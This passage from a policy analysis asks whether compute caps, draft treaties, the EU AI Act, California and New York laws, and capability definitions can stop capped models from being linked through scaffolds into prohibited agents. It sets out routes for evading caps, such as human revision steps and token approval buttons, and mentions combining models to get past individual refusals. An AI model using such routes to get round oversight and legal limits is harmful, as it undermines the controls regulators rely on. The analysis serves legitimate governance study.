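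Aguirre's caps on computing power don't depend on this definition. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes limits of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total computation that goes into any output of an AI model and 10²⁰ FLOP a second on the rate at which AI runs. Companies would have to report anything above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. By his rough conversion, 10¹⁸ FLOP a second takes about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so 10²⁰ would take about 100,000. A cluster running at that rate would reach the 10²⁷ FLOP limit in 10⁷ seconds, a little under four months.

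In March 2025 no developer had trained a model with that much computing power. Aguirre concedes that a cap this high would probably not stop a dangerous AGI; he intends it mainly to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. His proposal would allow developers to build AGI below the cap under strict liability and a system of licences. A government would have to approve the developer's safety plan before training, and the developer would have to show before release that the risk of major harm was below a set level.

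The cap would also weaken over time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If leading models improved at the same rate, a system that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 1.6 × 10²⁶ in two years and about 6 × 10²⁵ in three. His plan would let an international agency lower the cap to compensate.

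Aguirre would enforce the limits with security features in the chips. A remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips, could license a fixed amount of computing at a time and restrict which chips connect to each other. These controls suit large training runs, which need thousands of closely linked chips, better than assembled agents, whose models can exchange text between separate data centres over the ordinary internet. He also wants each output eventually to carry a secure record of the computing power behind it. A regulator could then add up the contributions of several models without inspecting their chips.

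### Copies, offspring and tools

A cap on outputs needs a rule about which computations belong to an output. Aguirre would include every computation that could have changed the output if its own result had been different. That covers running the model, training it and preparing its data. If another AI model produced some of the data, its training counts too, and so on back to the point where a person significantly changed the input.

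Under this rule, the total for a fine-tuned model, which somebody has trained further for a particular purpose, includes the original model's total plus the extra training. The total for a distilled model, a smaller one trained on the output of a larger one, also includes the larger model's total. A developer therefore could not use a model above the cap to train one that counted as below it.

Linked models add up in the same way, because the total covers "all neural networks" that contribute to an output. Suppose five companies each train a model with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An answer that draws on all five has a total of at least 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times the cap. If the five are instead specialised versions of one model that took 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and each specialisation took another 0.5 × 10²⁶, each version still has a total of 6 × 10²⁶. But the rule appears to count their shared training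 only once, so together they come to 8 × 10²⁶, which is legal. A hundred identical copies of one model would add only the computing power needed to run them. This is awkward because Tomašev and colleagues saw an advantage in using copies of a single model.

The five models would break the speed limit only if they ran at the same time. If each runs at 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second and needs ten seconds for its part, running them together uses 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP a second, which is over the limit. Running them in turn takes fifty seconds and stays within it. This is hardly a loophole, since the limit is meant to slow the work down. A small firm would never come near the limit, because each model in this example would need about 30,000 H100s.

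Aguirre's wording is inconsistent about combinations. The limit on speed applies to "an AI system (of connected neural networks and other software)", but his table of risk tiers prohibits "any model" that exceeds either cap. Read literally, the table applies the caps to each model separately.

Aguirre doesn't want to stop people from combining models. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* describes the "Tool AI" he would permit as lacking at least one of the three properties, such as a narrow system that beats every human at one task or a general system that answers questions but takes no action. He also recommends composite systems, in which several AI models and some ordinary software work together in ways that people can follow. None of the parts would be close to AGI, and only the whole would be highly general and capable. He hopes that limits on computing power will make this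 the practical way to build AI by ruling out a single enormous model.

So the cap would encourage developers to build assemblies, which Aguirre counts in its favour. His composite system differs from a prohibited agent in being under human control. People must make the important decisions. Where the system acts alone, its makers must guarantee limits on what it can do and give a probability that the guarantee will fail. But a user who controls the scaffold can probably remove a human-approval step with very little work. Aguirre acknowledges that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

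### Other proposed bans

In November 2025, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published a draft treaty. It would cap each training run at 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's figure, and further training of an existing model at 10²³. Governments would also monitor training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The draft counts each run separately, so linking finished models does not add to any total, but governments would know about many of the models that someone might link.

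*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan associated with the campaign group ControlAI, relies more on outright bans. Aguirre says it would send all frontier development through one international body and ban categories of AI instead of setting graded restrictions. He would support it, but thinks it needs even more political will than his own plan. A ban on a category can cover an assembled agent no matter how little computing power went into each part, as long as the whole agent belongs to that category.

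Sen. Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Rep. Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill of this type in Congress on 23 September 2026. The 3 September announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, said the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that it remains in committee.

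The sponsors' definition of superintelligence became narrower during those three weeks. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that accompanied the first announcement, covers systems that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". A system as good as a competent professional at many kinds of work could meet the first definition but not the second. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity, even if it is worse than people at most other things.

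The earlier summary also covered a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level capabilities. That phrase isn't in the later press release, but press releases are simplified, so it may still be in the bill. The phrase is important for assembled agents because without it, a seller could argue that the ban applies only once someone has finished building the prohibited system.

Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. If so, the bill defines its permanent ban by capability and its pause by computing power. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar said the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

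Two other proposals count different things. Senator Josh Hawley's bill of September 2025 would require federal testing of advanced AI but not ban it. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the testing programme would have to assess systems that can work alone for long periods, match people in most domains and perhaps modify themselves to escape control. A draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) would halt the construction of new AI data centres, which it defines by their "buildings, equipment, structures, and other stationary items". A firm could link models in existing data centres without building any of these.

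### The laws already enacted

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and presumes such a risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This count includes the computing power used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data. The developer must test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and may consider the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

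Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a firm that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties if its changes used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Writing a planner and connecting a memory to the model takes almost no computing power, so it would fall far below that threshold.

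The Act separately regulates AI systems by their use, with stricter rules for purposes such as hiring. Those rules can cover an assembled agent, but they apply because of what it is used for, regardless of how powerful it is. Aguirre objects that the Act does not treat AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk, and so does nothing to prevent anyone from developing them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The total includes any later training the developer does on an earlier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same training threshold. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a covered one if the computing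 for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

| Rule | What it counts | Threshold | Fine-tuned or distilled models | Linked models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's caps | Computing power behind an output; running speed | 10²⁷ FLOP; 10²⁰ FLOP a second | Include the original's or the larger model's training | Added together, though "any model" in one table leaves this unclear |
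| Draft treaty | Computing power of each training run | 10²⁴ FLOP | Lower cap of 10²³ for further training | Apparently not added |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Capability for the ban; computing power for the pause | Better than people in most domains, or able to disempower humanity; reportedly 10²⁵ for the pause | Covered if "easily" modified, in the early summary | Probably judged as one system for the ban; unclear for the pause |
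| EU AI Act | Computing power used to train a model, or its capabilities | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | Fine-tuning counts; a new developer takes over above one-third | Each model counted separately |
| California SB 53 | Developers, by the models they have trained | 10²⁶ FLOP; $500 million revenue for extra duties | The developer's later training counts | Each model counted separately |
| New York RAISE Act (June 2025 version) | Developers, by the models they have trained | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in computing | Distilled models covered above $5 million | Each model counted separately |

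### A firm that links five models

Suppose a firm of twenty people licenses five models from five companies. Each model has used 60% of the training a given rule allows, so no rule covers any of them alone. The firm trains nothing itself, but it adds memory, tools and a planner that divides a goal into tasks and assigns them. Suppose also that the combined system can do what the lawmakers were worried about, which would have to be tested.

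The California and New York laws would not apply to this firm, because they regulate developers who train large models. The European Act's threshold applies to each model separately. The five models together have used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the threshold, but none has passed it individually. The European Commission could perhaps designate one of the five because of the tools it now has, but the new duties would fall mainly on the company that trained the model, which may not know about the firm that supplied the tools. The draft treaty's cap would not apply either, because no single training run has exceeded it.

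Under Aguirre's proposal, the agent would be at three times the cap according to the phrase "all neural networks" and below the cap according to the phrase "any model". Even under the stricter phrase, the firm could avoid the cap. Four of the models could prepare material overnight, an employee could revise it in the morning, and the fifth model could use the revised version to finish the job. If the revision is a "significant change", the count restarts there and includes only the fifth model, at 6 × 10²⁶. Aguirre doesn't define a significant change, so a two-minute revision might qualify. An agent that avoided the cap this way could still need a licence under his tiers, which depend on capability. The licence would at least require the firm to make a safety case before deploying the agent.

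The Sanders and Casar bill is the most likely to cover the finished agent. If the agent counts as one "artificial intelligence system", the phrase in Sanders and Casar's early summary, then what matters is how the whole agent performs, regardless of the size of its parts. The bill would also apply to people other than the assembler, since Tom's Guide reports that it would prohibit acquiring or distributing superintelligence as well as developing and deploying it.

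It is much less clear when the offence begins. If adding a planner counts as an easy modification, each of the five companies may have been selling a prohibited system before the firm bought anything. If it doesn't count, because linking a model to others changes nothing inside the model, nobody has broken the law until the firm finishes the agent. ATF had to draw a similar line for unfinished receivers.

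The pause may or may not cover five models trained separately, depending on the bill's full definition of a "system trained on" more than 10²⁵ operations. The bill would also punish anyone who attempts to "violate or circumvent" its prohibitions, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals. A firm that chose five small models because the law had paused large ones might be circumventing it, while one that built the same agent that way because small models were cheaper probably would not be. Prosecutors would have to look for evidence of motive in emails and planning documents, as they do in export cases that depend on what a seller knew.

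### Regulating the developer instead

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should apply to large AI developers as organisations. It would cover a company based on, for example, its annual spending on AI research. The law could then address the company's conduct as a whole, including its security and its internal use of models before release.

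One of their reasons is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. Developers can now improve results by letting a model do more computing while it works on an answer, which a training threshold doesn't count. A large developer also has many models and versions, and some of the risk comes from practices they all share. A developer's annual spending is easier to check than what every model was built from, and a high spending threshold exempts start-ups and universities. California's revenue test already partly takes this approach.

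If the invented firm spends $5 million a year, such a law would not cover it, because a high spending threshold is meant to exempt businesses that spend so little. Lawmakers could lower the threshold enough to cover the firm, but the law would then also cover a great many companies that build customer-service software from the same models, and would lose most of the advantage that Ball and Ramakrishnan claim for the approach.

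The law would still cover any of the five suppliers large enough to qualify, and could require them to watch for customers who use their models as part of something bigger. That might work if a supplier runs the model on its own computers and can see the requests, though it would see only a fifth of the agent's work. It would not work for a model that anyone can download, because the supplier has no contact with users after they download it. A supplier whose model had used only 60% of the permitted training might also be too small for the law to cover.

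## Can capped models be assembled into an agent that the cap was meant to prevent?

The firm that linked five models posed a legal problem only if its combined system could do what lawmakers feared. Experiments on assembled systems have found large gains on some tasks, mainly those that divide into separate parts or have answers that software can check. On other tasks, the assembled systems did worse than a single model.

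### Four sources of gain

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. It can't look up today's share prices, and it is unreliable at long sums. A scaffold can give it tools. When the model writes a request for a search or a calculation, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The scaffold can also provide memory. A model can read only a limited amount at once, so the scaffold stores notes and earlier work and supplies them again when they are relevant.

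A scaffold can also ask a model the same question many times and choose among the answers, which vary. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, twenty independent attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one success. But the scaffold needs a way to pick out the right answer, such as a majority vote, a test that runs the code, or a second model that rates the attempts. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a mathematical analysis, concludes that extra attempts are a better use of computing power than extra training if the judge is good and the task is easy enough. The advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

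To divide the work, a planner splits a goal into subtasks and sends each to a model with suitable instructions, tools or training. Each model has less to read and is less likely to lose track, and several can work at once. However, the models have to send each other summaries, which leave things out.

Finally, a model can use more computing power on a single answer by first writing out a long chain of intermediate steps, which developers now train "reasoning models" to do. Repeated attempts and teams of models usually need more computing power too, so a test of whether teamwork helps has to give the single model an equal amount.

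### Compute-equivalent gain

Additions to a model, such as a calculator or a voting scheme, are hard to compare when they improve scores on different tests. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) expresses each improvement as the increase in training compute that would raise the score by the same amount. If a model trained with computing power *C* gets a certain score with an addition, and a model without it would need *C*′ to get the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*.

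For example, Toolformer was a small model with a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates, although GPT-3 was trained with about twenty times as much compute. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20. On translation the gain was about 1, which means no improvement, even though Toolformer had a translation tool.

| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computing power per answer |
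|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on three kinds of test; none in translation | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Memory (retrieving stored text) | over 43 on one dataset; almost none on some others | under 3.3% | up to 1.1 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a maths test | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Agent scaffold (LATS) | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 times |
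| Writing out the reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |

Most of the gains in the survey exceeded 5, but Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure. The survey probably also overstates the gains, because researchers tend to publish the techniques that work and to test them where they work best. And a gain of 20 on arithmetic improves a model much less overall than twenty times the training would, because the extra training would improve it at nearly everything.

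The LATS result comes closest to testing a cap. LATS is a scaffold that has a model write code, test it, reflect on what went wrong and search among alternatives. Using GPT-3.5, it beat a plainly prompted GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had used ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. A training compute cap set between the two models would have banned GPT-4 but allowed the LATS agent that beat it.

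### What a fivefold gain does to a cap

Suppose the law caps training at *T* and a scaffold gives a gain of 5. On tasks where the scaffold helps, a model trained to the cap performs like one trained with 5*T*. Each of the firm's five models used 60% of the permitted training, so one of them in this scaffold would perform like a model trained with 3*T*. That equals the combined training of all five, so the firm would not need the other four.

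To restore the intended limit, a legislature could lower the cap to *T*/5, but it would have to lower it again whenever scaffolds improved. Each reduction would leave people who use models without scaffolds with less capable ones. Davidson and colleagues suggest a similar "safety buffer", with protective measures starting below the level of capability that seems dangerous today. It is hard to say how large the buffer should be, because it depends on how the gains from different additions combine. If two additions each gave a fivefold gain and the gains multiplied, the cap would have to fall to *T*/25. But if both corrected the same weakness, the second would add little.

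The gain may also depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) shows that the gain from a better training method can change with the amount of training. The same is probably true of scaffolds. For instance, putting solved examples in the prompt does little for small models and much more for large ones. Suppose a scaffold gives a gain of 5 to a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP but only 2 to a model trained with 10²³. A regulator who assumed a constant gain of 5 would overestimate what people could do under a cap of 10²³ FLOP.

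This matters if lawmakers choose *T* after testing models without scaffolds, or if scaffolds improve after the law passes. If they test models in good scaffolds, the cap already accounts for the gain.

### Newer estimates

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) that the gain from early reasoning models was about 10 on maths and science tests, with a range of 1 to 100. Roughly half came from training in reasoning and half from longer answers. The figure is rough because the researchers had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from.

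Developers can partly make up for less training by using more computing power when a model answers questions. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), ten times as many attempts at a maths test helped about as much as five times the training. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates that a developer who cuts training by a factor of 10 must use about 25 times as much computing power on each answer. His own example suggests that evading a cap could take less than that. To match the score of models with ten times the training on a hard science test, the smaller models produced 1.6 million tokens (pieces of text) instead of 111,300, about 14 times as many. Smaller models also typically use less computing power per token.

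A 25-fold penalty is heavy for a company with millions of customers but light for somebody who wants to do one prohibited thing once. It may also be temporary. Ruiloba Portilla calculates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests has been falling about 73-fold a year. At that rate, the penalty would disappear in about nine months, although a cap might slow the fall, since part of it comes from better models.

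This substitution has a limit. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that people might amplify a model below a legal threshold until it matched models above it, but noted that many techniques eventually stop helping, however much computing power they get. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, assumes that one technique can replace at most a 10- to 100-fold increase in training, and that combinations rarely go far beyond that. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off in every period he examined, and that models with more training did better at any given answer length.

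He wrote the analysis on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft treaty relies on training caps, and he concludes that caps remain workable. His data support that conclusion for large gaps in training compute. A model trained at the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is unlikely to match one trained with a thousand times as much compute, but might well match one trained with ten times as much. He also found that on most tests the point where scores level off has been moving outwards.

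He mentions another route that he could not test directly with his data. A developer could run a small model with a lot of compute, keep its best answers and train the next small model on them. The next model would produce answers of that quality with little compute and without the original scaffold.

### A million moves without a mistake

One striking experiment with small models used the Towers of Hanoi, a children's puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with twenty discs takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models had failed beyond five or six discs because a single mistake ruins the solution.

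Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the twenty-disc puzzle with gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training. They gave each move to a fresh copy of the model, which saw only the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move. The scaffold sampled answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

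If a single answer is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, a lead of *k* votes picks the right one with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

A model that is right 99% of the time would make a mistake about once every hundred moves. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces that to about one mistake in a million moves, which gives a 34% chance of finishing the whole puzzle correctly. With a lead of four, the chance is 99%. The actual model was more than 99% accurate, and a lead of three was enough.

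This shows that a scaffold can make an unreliable model extremely reliable at long, routine work. The small models made errors on single moves about as often as more advanced ones, so a cap on training would hardly have affected the result. But Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, and all the moves were of the same simple kind. They distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and tested only the first at this scale. A conventional program of a few lines can also solve the puzzle.

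They also see a safety advantage in the method. Small models that are each given one narrow step are easier to check and have less opportunity to cooperate in something harmful. That is reassuring if the builder wants the assembly to be safe, but it gives a regulator no protection against someone deliberately evading a cap.

### When several agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of agents with a single agent running the same model. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, with equal computing budgets for teams and single agents. The agents in a team either worked separately, followed a coordinator's instructions, debated each other, or both followed a coordinator and debated.

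In financial analysis, the average success rate rose from 35% for a single agent to 63% for a team with a coordinator, because one agent could study company filings while others read the news or assessed operations. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent on a planning task set in the game Minecraft, where the single agent succeeded 57% of the time and agents working separately succeeded only 17% of the time. Each step of that task depended on the one before, so teams used their budget looking up the same recipe and telling each other about it. Teams were also slightly worse at fixing software. Averaged over all the tasks and team arrangements, using a team made almost no difference.

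The fraction *e* in the combination formula therefore varies with the task as well as with the number of parts. Kim and colleagues also found that using a team tended to stop improving results once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, which suggests that weaker models gain more from teamwork.

Because the budgets were equal, the improvement in financial analysis must have come from dividing the work. Equal budgets also make the losses less reassuring for a regulator, since an evader can buy more computing power for the team. The teams were also small, with at most four agents, and on two of the six benchmarks each combination was tested on only twenty tasks.

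### One model, two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, got very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 in two scaffolds. The test is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The model's best score was 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's own memory features, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the test.

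Those two figures come from different reasoning settings. At the highest setting the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, and at the low setting they were 17.5% and 98.0%. In the standard scaffold, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other scaffold kept its private reasoning from one move to the next and summarized long histories. On the games solved in both scaffolds, the one that kept the reasoning used about half as many tokens, so extra computing power does not explain the difference.

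OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize ran the Astra tests itself.

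These results are good evidence that a regulator can badly underestimate a model by testing it in the wrong scaffold. They are weaker evidence that a cap can be evaded, because Astra is one of the most powerful models in existence and worked alone. OpenAI also trains its models to use these memory features, so the better scaffold may have restored an ability the standard one had removed. Weaker models may not benefit as much. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a contest entry built on OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-120b that scored best with all its extra machinery turned off, although a single entry is weak evidence.

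### The patchwork hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues call a general intelligence made up of many limited agents a "patchwork AGI". They expect one largely for economic reasons. The most powerful model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialists and software that sends each job to the right one. Shared standards already let agents find and use one another's tools, and each new specialist adds something the others can use.

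A patchwork AGI could form without anyone intending it. The network might improve gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better coordinator, and people might not notice at first. To spot one, Tomašev and colleagues would look for networks that routinely solve problems in many fields that no member can solve alone. They would also count a network that relies on people for some of the work as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and hired humans only for narrow tasks.

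A cap on single models would strengthen the economic argument, because customers who wanted more capability could no longer buy a larger model. But the hypothesis is a forecast, and its example, the financial report, is the kind of work that is easiest to divide.

Sceptics reply that errors accumulate. If a job has ten steps and an agent gets each right 90% of the time, it finishes the whole job correctly only 35% of the time. Voting solved this problem in the Towers of Hanoi because the right move was nearly always the most common answer. But suppose one step needs a difficult judgement, which the model gets right 40% of the time, and it otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. By the formula above, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of getting that step right to 23%, so the whole job can succeed at most 23% of the time, however reliable the other steps are.

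More copies of the model don't help with such a step, because they have the same weaknesses and are poor at catching one another's mistakes. Different models may do better if they make different mistakes. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which the benefit of adding agents levelled off or reversed, and lists redundant answers and lack of diversity among the reasons.

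Kim and colleagues report that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. This supports the sceptics less than it seems to, because the figures are estimates of the extra work that poor coordination caused. The share of tasks that failed rose only by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3, and the amplification figure did not significantly predict success once the researchers allowed for other differences between the teams.

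The sceptics have the better case about fully general intelligence, since general work requires many judgements that nobody can quickly check. But a cap meant to prevent particular dangerous acts could still fail, because an assembly needs to be good only at those acts. Some of them also give immediate feedback. For example, an intruder learns at once whether a stolen password works. Researchers have already combined models to produce harmful results that the models refused or failed to produce individually.

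### The missing test

None of these experiments compares an assembly of capped models with a single model above the cap on the kind of work a cap is meant to prevent. LATS came closest, but it used one model from the early 2020s on short exercises.

Researchers could run a better test without a real cap by imagining one between two existing models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger one used about nine times as much training compute. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model scored higher at every answer length when each model worked alone. Researchers would build the best agent they can from copies of the smaller model, then give the same long tasks in several fields to that agent, the larger model alone, and the larger model in an equally good scaffold. If the agent matches the larger model alone, a cap based on tests of models without scaffolds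 has failed on those tasks. If it also matches the larger model in a scaffold, the extra training made no difference to what people could do.

The researchers would then repeat the test with several different small models that fall under the same imaginary cap, since the models may make different mistakes. They would also need to vary the budget, because an assembly that succeeds only at a thousand times the cost is a much smaller threat than one that succeeds at ten times. A success would show that capped models can be combined to get around the cap on the tasks tested, but a failure would be harder to interpret because someone might later build a better scaffold from the same models.

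## Can a definition based on capability prohibit an assembled agent?

A capability-based definition classifies an AI system by what it can do when tested. The tester doesn't need to know how many models the system contains, who trained them or how much computing power went into each. The firm that linked five permitted models might escape a limit on training compute, but it couldn't use the size of those models as a defence if the finished agent failed a test. The legislature also wouldn't have to keep tightening the definition as training methods improved, as it would with a cap on computing power.

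Suppose a legislature proposed this rule: "No one may build or operate an AI system that can, without human direction, do most kinds of intellectual work as well as a skilled professional." The rule combines autonomy, generality and competence, roughly the three properties in Aguirre's definition of AGI. To enforce it, an official would need to be able to measure all three.

### Autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent by the part its user plays.

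| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for an important action |
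| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can press an emergency off-switch |

Scales like this can work in law. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the standard levels of driving automation, which regulators and industry use. But AI has several competing scales, so a statute that referred to "level 3" would have to specify which scale it meant. In one by Morris and colleagues, described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), "consultant" and "collaborator" describe the AI's role instead of the user's, and they come in the opposite order.

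Feng and colleagues define a user as any person or AI that makes the initial request. That definition is useful to engineers but would create a loophole in a ban. In the five-model agent, the planner is the user of the other four models. If each of those does nothing until the planner calls on it, each is at level 1, even when no person is involved after the work begins. To close that loophole, the legislature would have to apply the scale to the whole system and count only human users.

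Autonomy is also easy to change. Feng and colleagues treat it as a design decision separate from capability, and show how one agent with the same model and tools could run at any of the five levels. If a ban covered only level 5, a seller could add an approval button and call the product level 4. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent that can earn money after one simple approval is about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs none, and they worry that users will approve requests without reading them. Such a ban might also cover nothing on the market, since *Defining AI Agents* reports that no fully autonomous agents are yet in operation.

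To measure autonomy, they propose an "assisted evaluation". The agent first tries a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of the pass mark, a user helps, at first only by approving or rejecting actions and then by giving advice, until the agent passes. Its level depends on the least help it needed. This would solve the problem of the unnecessary approval button, since an agent that passes without it is at level 5. However, the result depends on where the pass mark is set, so the test measures competence as well as autonomy. An agent that completes 70% of the tasks alone is at level 5 if the pass mark is 60% and at a lower level if it is 80%.

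These levels don't describe what an agent can affect. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates who must approve an action from what the agent's tools can reach and whether anyone can undo the result. An agent that runs unsupervised all day with only a calculator is at level 5 and almost harmless, while one that consults its user but controls a payment system is at level 3, and one careless answer could cost a lot of money.

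### Generality

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed test of generality. It defines AGI as AI with mental abilities at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It adapts the tests psychologists use on people to measure ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories.

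Hendrycks and colleagues regard search tools and very long inputs as "capability contortions", which mask a weakness in memory without fixing it. That is reasonable in a study of intelligence, but an assembled agent consists largely of such workarounds. If a grader doesn't count the scaffold's stored notes as memory, the agent could lose 10 points even though it can look up what it did last week. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises the definition for letting the tester decide how to treat memory and how to weight the abilities. It also notes that the definition doesn't specify whether performance under prompting is enough.

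The battery could also make an assembly look better than it is. Suppose each of five models scores the full 10 points in a different two of the ten abilities and 4 points in the other eight. Each model totals 52, less than GPT-5, but an assembly whose planner sent every question to the right specialist would score 100. Real work mixes abilities, though. Understanding a film, an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, takes hearing, vision and working memory together, and the assembly might do it badly because no single model is good at all three.

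A single total would make a poor legal threshold in any case. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with no long-term memory could score 90% and still be severely limited. They accept that other weights would be reasonable and that different graders may reach different scores, so each side in a court case could hire its own grader and present a different total. The total also includes abilities that have little to do with danger. For example, an agent that cannot hear loses 10 points but may be just as good at breaking into computer networks. Hendrycks and colleagues define "cyberwarfare AI" and "pandemic AI" separately, and note that some dangerous types of AI could arrive before AGI. A legislature worried mainly about those dangers could test for them directly, but it would then be banning something other than general AI.

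### Competence

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, measures competence by a "time horizon". This is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the time horizon isn't how long the agent can keep running.

A legislature would also have to decide how reliable the agent must be. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent's chance of completing a task of length *t* is

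1 / (1 + *t*/*h*),

where *h* is its 50% horizon. If *h* is 12 hours, the agent completes half of all twelve-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only on tasks of three hours, and 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes. Whether such an agent "can do a day's work" depends on which of these figures the law uses.

METR's tasks all involve software, so they give little information about an agent that negotiates contracts or persuades voters. Officials also cannot infer an assembly's horizon from the horizons of its models. Suppose a model has a two-hour horizon and a forty-hour project is divided into twenty two-hour tasks. If the model attempts each task once, its chance of finishing the project is less than one in a million. If software can recognise a failure and the agent can try each task up to ten times, the chance rises to 98%, provided the attempts are independent. Officials would therefore have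 to test the assembled agent in its own scaffold.

### Three horizons for one model

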